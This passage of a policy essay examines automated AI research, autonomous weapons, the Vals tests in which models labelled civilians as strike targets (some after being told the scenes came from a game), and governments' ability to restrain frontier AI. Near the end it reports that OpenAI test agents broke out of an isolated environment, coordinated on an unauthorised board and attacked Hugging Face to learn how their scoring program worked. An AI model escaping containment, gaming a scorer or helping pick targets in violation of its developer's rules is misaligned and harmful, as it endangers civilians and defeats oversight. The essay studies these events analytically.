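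Automated research could leave people with fewer of those decisions, because the agents copy the field's habits. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the agents' proposals for reducing flattery used one approach and 95 percent of those for reducing power-seeking used another, following the published literature. When the researchers accepted only unusual proposals, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audit but worse in the flattery audit. The agents did switch approaches for two other faults when an alternative scored higher.

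The choice of what to measure may therefore bind later systems more than any particular method. The agents could work on these ten faults because tests for them already existed. If nobody has thought to test for a fault, automated researchers have no score to improve, and they could pass the fault from one generation of systems to the next while reducing all the measured ones.

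## Machines already built to kill, and what they show

The argument's third premise is that people are already making harmful choices, because they are programming machines to kill. Taken literally, this has been true since 1980, when the US Navy began equipping ships with a gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. How worrying this is depends on which decisions people still make, and that varies greatly between weapons.

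### Degrees of human control

Military writers usually describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for someone to approve each attack. With a person on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch, for instance because the weapon has no radio link. Many weapons can be set to work in more than one of these ways.

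States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely quoted definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A gun that fires by itself under a sailor's supervision is therefore autonomous, while a drone that chases a tank its pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous. A weapon doesn't need to use AI to meet the definition. The directive also excludes mines, although a landmine attacks whoever steps on it without an operator's involvement.

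The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a person in the loop, though people often assume it does. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. These rules are department policy, so a later secretary could change them without asking Congress.

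### From ship guns to attack drones

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing naval cannon with its own radar. A crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile skimming the waves. In automatic mode, the Phalanx's computer picks out objects whose speed and course make them a threat, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. The crew decide when to switch this mode on and can stop it.

The Phalanx can fire at the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the one on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to divert a missile, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. But leaving the decision to people can be worse. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was not in automatic mode.

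The Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990, carries a warhead and crashes into enemy radars. Its crew choose a search area and load a list of radar signals. The Harpy circles until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source. The crew may not know at launch whether the area contains a radar, so the machine selects the particular target. This works because a military radar is easy for a computer to recognise, but the Harpy can't identify people standing next to the antenna.

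*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes older weapons of this kind as either remotely operated or autonomous only "within a very narrow scope". The Phalanx and the Harpy fit that description. Newer drones use cameras and image recognition, so in principle they can look for almost anything, including people.

The most famous example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used it, along with other drones, against retreating troops a year earlier. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or document a particular attack in which one chose its own target, although some newspapers claimed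 that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack. Even an attack without a data link may not be autonomous, since the operator may have marked the target before the link dropped.

Pilots steer many drones in Ukraine by video over a radio link, and jamming often cuts the link on the final approach. Developers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked and follows it to impact. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drones with AI navigation can often do with one or two aircraft what used to take eight or nine. At that ratio, an army that gave up the software would need at least four times as many drones for the same result.

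A drone that can follow a target needs no new hardware to choose one, because software that can keep a truck in view can also search for trucks. Several reports describe drones that do this, but none is conclusive. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that Russia's Lancet, another drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has autonomous targeting. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones in a test had authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons.

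A strike in July 2026 has more evidence behind it. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) summarises reporting by *The New York Times* on a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and other experts who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia computer chip and concluded that people had sent the drone to the area but that its AI had picked the object to attack. If they are right, the attack was fully autonomous. However, wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did in its last few seconds, and the Ukrainian investigators belong to one side in the war.

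The US military can automate a drone's flying and still have a person decide when to fire. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in California in which an AI-enabled drone launched an air-to-air missile after a person made the decision to fire.

| System | What the machine decides | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Which incoming objects to shoot at | When to use automatic mode, and whether to stop it |
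| Harpy | Which radar to hit | The search area and the types of radar |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Possibly the target | Where to send it, and possibly the target |
| Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance | How to follow the target to impact | The target |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Reportedly the target | The area |
| Lavender | Whom to recommend as a target | Whether to attack |

### Twenty seconds per target

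Lavender, the last system in the table, is Israeli software that fires nothing and isn't a weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Human Rights Watch describes it as a machine-learning system that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025). HuffPost's *Israeli ‘AI Targeting System’ Has Caused Huge Civilian Casualty Count In Gaza* summarises an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972, in which unnamed intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man.

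The same sources said a check of a random sample had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,000 people on a list of 30,000. Confirming that a target is a man doesn't catch these errors, because a man mistaken for a militant still passes. The Israeli military denies much of the story. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently, according to UPI's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* (2024). Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, but the officers' account shows how a person can be in the loop and still decide very little.

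A minimum time for review would not fix that. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The reviewers in the +972 story took four times as long. Whether a review is a real check depends on what the reviewer can learn in the time available and whether anyone expects them to reject an attack.

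Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that people should worry less about full autonomy and more about whether the systems that assist soldiers are fit for the conditions they are used in. Those systems now include language models. An Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack of October 2023. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Democracy Now! that in one case people were put on a target list because a model translating intercepted Arabic had taken "payment" to mean "payload". Opinio Juris reports that language models also helped identify and rank targets in the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026.

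On the first day of that war, 28 February, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). The strike made AI targeting a public issue, although nobody has publicly shown that a model picked out the school.

### The Pentagon and Claude

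Until a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms in 2026, the makers of frontier models could treat lethal autonomy as someone else's concern. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the military use Claude for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Its own directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so that permission would have covered weapons Anthropic had ruled out.

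In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, ordered its removal from the department's systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic argued in court that the law was meant for sabotage and malicious code. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating how the product works. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Another federal judge, in California, had already rejected a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic said it was considering further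 review.

Anthropic is less opposed to such weapons than the dispute suggests. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a statement in which Amodei says they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He objected that today's models are "simply not reliable enough". He was asking the Pentagon to wait, and a more reliable model would presumably meet his objection.

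The Pentagon has suppliers other than Anthropic. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that when a military buys models from several companies, each company has less power to enforce its own rules. It cites a report that Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly includes wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision, which is close to the Pentagon's existing policy. Anthropic's refusal may have caused the military some delay and trouble, but nothing suggests that it stopped a weapon.

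### Vals's simulated battlefield

Two months after the ruling, an outside test suggested that Claude would readily help pick targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes experiments by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, who gave commercial models a narrow role in a weapons system. They did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which the models usually refuse to do.

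Jaff and Ozerov built a fictional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, saved almost 200 simulated drone views of it, and asked models to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of responses to a plain request, and that in some scenes it drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra marked a target in only 6 percent of responses, but that this rose to 92 percent when the researchers told it the scene came from a video game.

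Another experiment imitated a drone survey. The model looked at a series of pictures and reported whether people were visible in each. After each positive report, a strike followed and the model saw the aftermath. Most models continued the survey. In a run that Vals shows, Astra worked through all 30 locations, and pictures of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Opus 5.5 stopped in one run, after strikes on two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, it wrote that its answers seemed to be "the confirmation step before strikes on people" and that it would not continue.

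The last experiment used real satellite images of Minab, where the school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, and OpenAI's three models never did. With so few trials, the true rate for Opus could be from about half to four fifths.

The drone pictures were mostly artificial, and a model that notices this may reasonably conclude that nobody is in danger. Telling it that a computer-generated scene comes from a game is also close to the truth. But Opus 5.5 also gave targeting information from real footage of the war in Ukraine, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which at first refused, gave it after being told the footage was from a game. The percentages count responses with at least one target, so they do not measure accuracy. Vals did not test the versions that companies might supply to armies, or establish how well any of these models would work in a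 weapon. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that general-purpose models are too slow and too large to guide most drones in real time. The researchers thought a more immediate danger was that someone would use these models to label large amounts of combat video, then train a small, fast targeting system on the labels.

Kornbluh lists the Vals findings among her reasons for saying that the window to control AI is closing. They show that the companies had neglected this kind of misuse, which supports her complaint about self-regulation, but they are poor evidence about timing. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of satellite responses. Less than a year later, Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. Vals connects the change in Claude to a new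 statement of principles that Anthropic published in January, which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. Opus 5.5 may also simply be better at reading satellite images. Either way, the behaviour changed too much between models to be locked in.

Part of the problem also looks easy to fix. None of the requests triggered an automatic filter like those companies already use against requests about biological weapons. Anthropic told reporters that the examples broke its rules and that more safeguards were coming soon, and OpenAI said it was also adding some. Filters would not help with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which marked targets in 78 percent of responses, because its weights are open and anyone can run it without one.

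### What follows from the weapons

Campaigners often cite these weapons as proof that the people who build AI do not put human safety first. This is partly true of weapons builders by definition, since a weapon is meant to be dangerous to somebody. The important question is how much care they take to avoid harming everyone else. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by the website Intelligibberish (2026), states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the +972 account is accurate, Israeli officers accepted a known error rate because checking properly would have taken too long. These cases are good evidence against the comforting assumption that nobody would let a machine choose whom to kill before knowing how often it chooses wrongly.

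Weapons such as the Harpy are weaker evidence about the AI laboratories, whose motives are mixed. The laboratories' models are getting closer to weapons work, though. Anthropic reported in September that people were already misusing AI models to develop conventional weapons, and its researchers showed that models can write the software that steers a simulated attack drone into a moving target. But Anthropic also gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its two restrictions.

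Evidence from Ukraine fairly strongly supports a different conclusion, that military demand entrenches dangerous designs. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which puts any drone that needs a person until the last moment at a disadvantage. An army that restored human control would lose more drones and hit fewer targets, and its enemy might not do the same. Restoring human control therefore differs from the late safety fixes that succeeded in other technologies, which mostly left the rest of the system working as before.

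Armies have nevertheless given up weapons they were used to. They had used anti-personnel mines for decades when most states banned them in 1997. But the US, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and by early 2026 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had left it because they feared a Russian attack. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army depended on them, which is an encouraging example for those who want early action. Neither case is strong evidence about drones, which are far more useful in battle than blinding lasers and harder to do without than mines.

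The weapons provide the least evidence about the danger that worries Christiano, a general system that pursues something its developers never wanted and resists correction. When the *Jarrett*'s gun fired at chaff, it was following its rules in a situation its designers had handled badly. The navy could change the rules or switch the gun off, and the gun did nothing to prevent either. Even a complete solution to Christiano's problem could leave a machine that kills whomever its owner tells it to.

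Armies have their own reasons to want reliable models, since a weapon that ignores its commander is of little use. But the commander's idea of reliability may conflict with the developer's. When Opus 5.5 refused to continue the survey, it behaved more or less as Anthropic wanted, though rather late. An officer running a real operation would have seen a system that stopped working halfway through. The Pentagon feared this in the contract dispute, and the appeals court thought the fear reasonable. During most of the Vals test, the models obeyed the user and broke the developer's rules. Asking whether a model does what people want is therefore too vague for military use, where the developer, the government and the user may all want different things.

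The two problems overlap when armies use general models in the decisions that lead to an attack. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats alignment as a national security problem because both the US and Chinese militaries want to use such models in intelligence and planning. A model with hidden faults would do more harm there than in an office. That is a reason for caution about particular uses, whether or not autonomous weapons already exist.

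### A deadline at the United Nations

Most claims about a closing window have no date, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave one for rules on autonomous weapons when he called in 2023 for a legally binding treaty by the end of 2026. States had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

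In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough but resolutions are not binding, the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a further one by 156 to 5. The US, which had voted in favour in 2024, was among the five against. In October 2026, with the support of 163 states, the committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument.

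Political will was also weakening elsewhere. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the US, signed a declaration at a 2024 summit on military AI, but only 35 of the 85 participants signed the next one.

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice" (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the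 US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections took up much of the week.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended early on Saturday 21 November. Governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to leave open whether it will be legally binding. The text uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls the agreement a significant achievement and says the possibility of a binding treaty is "still open; it's not closed", while the International Committee of the Red Cross says that "an opportunity has been missed".

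Both statements are reasonable. Guterres's target date will pass without a treaty, but governments will be as free to write one in January 2027 as they were in December. Armies' willingness to accept limits may be running out, though. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, from Khaama Press, quotes no diplomat who could say when it will run out. Brazil's ambassador said only that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

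The two-year delay will probably make a strong treaty harder to get. If the war in Ukraine continues, by 2028 both armies will have more drones that choose their own targets, along with factories, training and tactics built around them. When the CCW failed to ban landmines and cluster bombs, groups of willing states negotiated their own treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same without the consent of the United States or Russia, but the treaty would then not apply to the armies that worry them most.

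## Whether governments could still restrain AI later

A government that refuses to limit AI this year may no longer be able to do so next year, even if it changes its mind. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether the major governments could still restrain frontier AI development if they came to think it too dangerous. He tests one way they might do so, based on an international agreement that he and three colleagues proposed in 2025.

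Under this regime, governments would ban large training runs, restrict some research and gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. People could still use existing models, so the monitors would have to tell ordinary use from training. Each state would also let its rivals check that it was complying, because neither the US nor China would hold back for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, in which the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

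His fifteen ways of losing this option fall into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | | Existing chips spread out of sight; more factories learn to make them | Someone finds a way to fool the monitors |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less training compute | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
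| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; one that can copy itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspectors; nobody enforces the rules |

Most of the reversible developments are political, so today's lack of political will does not in itself prevent governments from restraining AI later. But the irreversible developments continue while governments decide whether to act.

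The developments also reinforce one another, and eight of them can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. Suppose smuggling and ordinary sales put many chips where no inspector can find them. These hidden chips hardly matter while a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips working together. But as algorithms improve, a hidden cluster that is too small this year becomes large enough a few years later, and somebody uses it to train a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could be sure the developer had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to watch every small cluster in the world that could run the model.

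Barnett counts a model as dangerous even if all it can do is substantially help build a more harmful one. He assumes that existing models do not yet meet this definition. METR's November estimate, that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, makes that assumption less certain for companies' internal models. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure when a model meets the definition.

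The gradings also depend on the demanding regime he chose. He argues that slowing or steering AI takes nearly the same machinery as halting it for governments that want to be very sure nobody is cheating. Governments with more modest aims could tolerate many untracked chips. Restraining a closed model can be simple. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Officials needed no register of chips, because Anthropic runs the models itself. However, the order only limited who could use the models and would not have stopped anyone from training a new one.

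### How fast a limit on compute wears out

A ban on large training runs gets weaker as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years before it has fallen a hundredfold is

t = ln 100 / ln g

Barnett cites estimates for g from 3 to 60. The hundredfold fall takes 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 60.

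Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. A high-end AI chip from 2023 performs roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second, so the training run would occupy about 80,000 chips for a year, which would be very hard to hide. If the compute needed fell a hundredfold, 800 chips could do the same job in a year. If it fell another hundredfold, 8 chips would be enough, and those fit in a single server. Reaching that point would take more than eight years if the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), but little more than two if it falls sixtyfold (g = 60).

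The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 60 is for catch-up, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level that others have already reached. Followers need less because they can read the leaders' papers and train on the answers of the leaders' models. If a ban stopped everyone from building a dangerous model, followers would have no such model to learn from. The slower rates are therefore probably a better guide to how long a ban would last if it started before anyone built such a model, and the faster ones to how long governments would have if it started afterward.

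Governments could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but every reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under a rule meant for a few laboratories. Slowing the research would gain more time. If restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold fall would take 11 years instead of four. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier, and a government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret, but neither fact would help with enforcement once AI systems can do the research.

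A developer could also split one large run among many small clusters, each of them legal. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious data flows, but he accepts that a skilled developer might disguise those flows.

### Lost chips and licensed chips

The regime works only if governments know where the chips are. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has a mixed record of tracking them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies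 until 23 November 2026. A week earlier, it had issued a rule against a simpler evasion, in which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

Legal sales could move far more chips than smuggling. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than eight times the largest number Barnett gives for training a frontier model. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned. Any that do ship would be easier to find than smuggled chips if China ever agreed to inspections, because a licence leaves a record of the buyer.

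Much of November's activity came from a scandal unrelated to dangerous AI. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Nvidia now also requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, a small step towards the tracking device that Barnett wants in every new chip.

Barnett's regime needs both chip tracking and an agreement with China. Tighter export rules make chips easier to track but the agreement harder to reach. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of Trump's November visit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

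### How long the leaders stay ahead

When a company keeps a dangerous model to itself, governments have some time before the public can download something similar. Narayanan and Kapoor put this lag at a few months at most, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the most capable models on average. No legislature can count on passing a law in three months, so officials would have to rely on powers they already had.

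Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even developers with tiny budgets will come close to the leaders. Their model compares a leading company, whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much computation for their money, and better algorithms make that computation go 2.8 times as far. The model measures performance by loss, which is lower when an AI predicts text better:

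L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A tenfold increase in C removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

If both developers start with $1,000, the leader pulls ahead for 3.3 years, until the gap in loss is about 0.20. The gap then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window". During it, rules can target a few organisations, which can also develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. Afterwards, thresholds such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP would no longer limit powerful AI to a few organisations.

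The same formula gives a more hopeful result if a danger appears at a fixed level of capability. The important measure is then how long after the leader the small developer reaches that level, and this delay grows over time, even if the two are getting closer in performance. The small developer needs 5.8 years to match what the leader achieved in 3, and 11.6 years to match what the leader achieved in 6.

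Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that faster investment could make AI safer, since a careful organisation would have capable systems to study long before the public did. If the leader's spending grew tenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold, it would take about 2.2 years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in three. The small developer would still need 5.8 years, so the window would be about ten months longer. But all the extra time comes from the capable model arriving sooner. That helps if researchers need such a model to study its faults, as Amodei believes, but not if a legislature has to act before the model exists. On Barnett's view, the earlier arrival only brings the irreversible moment forward.

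Neither result is a reliable forecast. Loss is a poor measure of what models can do, as OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which is calculated from loss, have shown. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more. They add that very small differences in loss may decide a contest between adversaries, and hacking is such a contest. In their data, cheap models have been catching up quickly with the best ones, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap looked constant or even growing. Companies that publish weights are also not limited to $1,000, which is one reason the lag in practice is months rather than years.

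### After the Hugging Face attack

Even if governments can still restrain AI, they have to want to, and an accident in July 2026 tested whether a warning would persuade them. From 11 to 13 July, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it thought was isolated. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

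Several responses had followed by early December.

| Response | What it involves | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | OpenAI delayed its largest training run until late August and halted other work in September; Anthropic suspended some risky training for several weeks | No |
| State laws | California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents; New York's law takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, but both states passed them before the attack |
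| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| US–China dialogue | A channel for reporting serious incidents, and exchanges about testing | No |
| Congress | Bills on shutdown powers, audits and incident reports | Not passed |
| UK Parliament | A committee called for a broad AI bill, but the government's September update listed none for frontier models | No |
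| EU leaders | A first full discussion of AI in November, and another in February | No |

Members of Congress responded quickly but passed nothing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers lacked a consensus that week and that Trump still opposed regulation.

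The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would apparently not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and that cost more than $100 million to train, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

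Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover unreleased models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A third proposal would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. These reviews are currently voluntary, under an executive order from June.

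None of these three bills would create the regime that Barnett describes, but the two with emergency powers could let a later government act much faster. With such a power already in law, an official could act within days of a warning, which is almost the only way to make use of a three-month lag. The power would not cover foreign developers, and officials could not use it to recall weights that people had already downloaded.

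The elections of 3 November improved the bills' chances. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the poll asked about the two issues together, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have cared more about electricity and water than about rogue agents. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a law that Trump opposes would need many Republicans. A few may be willing. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

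### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An agreement between the US and China would be the most important change for Barnett's regime, and the two governments have started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the talks would begin by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough.

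Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement commits neither army to much, because even an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target is involved in the decision.

Barnett would also begin with sharing information about AI, because it builds trust and helps each side judge how far the other has got. The next steps on his list, such as telling each other where the large data centres are, seem a long way off. In Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the US opposes global regulation and anything else that might restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He accepted, though, that the technology has some bad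 elements that need careful handling.

### Europe's response to being cut off

EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, but the attack was not the original reason for the meeting. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект уперше стане окремою темою саміту лідерів ЄС* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, shows that officials were already preparing the debate by 23 July. It says AI had become a matter of national security because some models can exploit software flaws. By November, The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* was also linking the meeting to alarm about rogue agents.

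The leaders talked mostly about investment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports plans to use about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", which are large AI computing centres. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* says the leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

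Europe wants its own computing power partly because the US cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. The cutoff was quick and effective, but it gave other countries a reason to make sure Washington could not do it again. Seven very large computing sites would be easy to find, but if these countries succeed, more governments will have to agree before anyone can restrain AI internationally. Barnett rates that change as difficult to reverse.

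### A policy window half open

In Kingdon's terms, the attack made the problem pressing, and lawmakers had proposals ready or wrote them within days, but the political conditions for passing a law were missing. In 1962, Congress and the president enacted a law less than three months after the news about thalidomide. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, there was no federal law on frontier models. The comparison is a little unfair, since thalidomide had deformed thousands of children and nobody died at Hugging Face. An accident that mainly harms one technology company may be too small to prompt a federal law.

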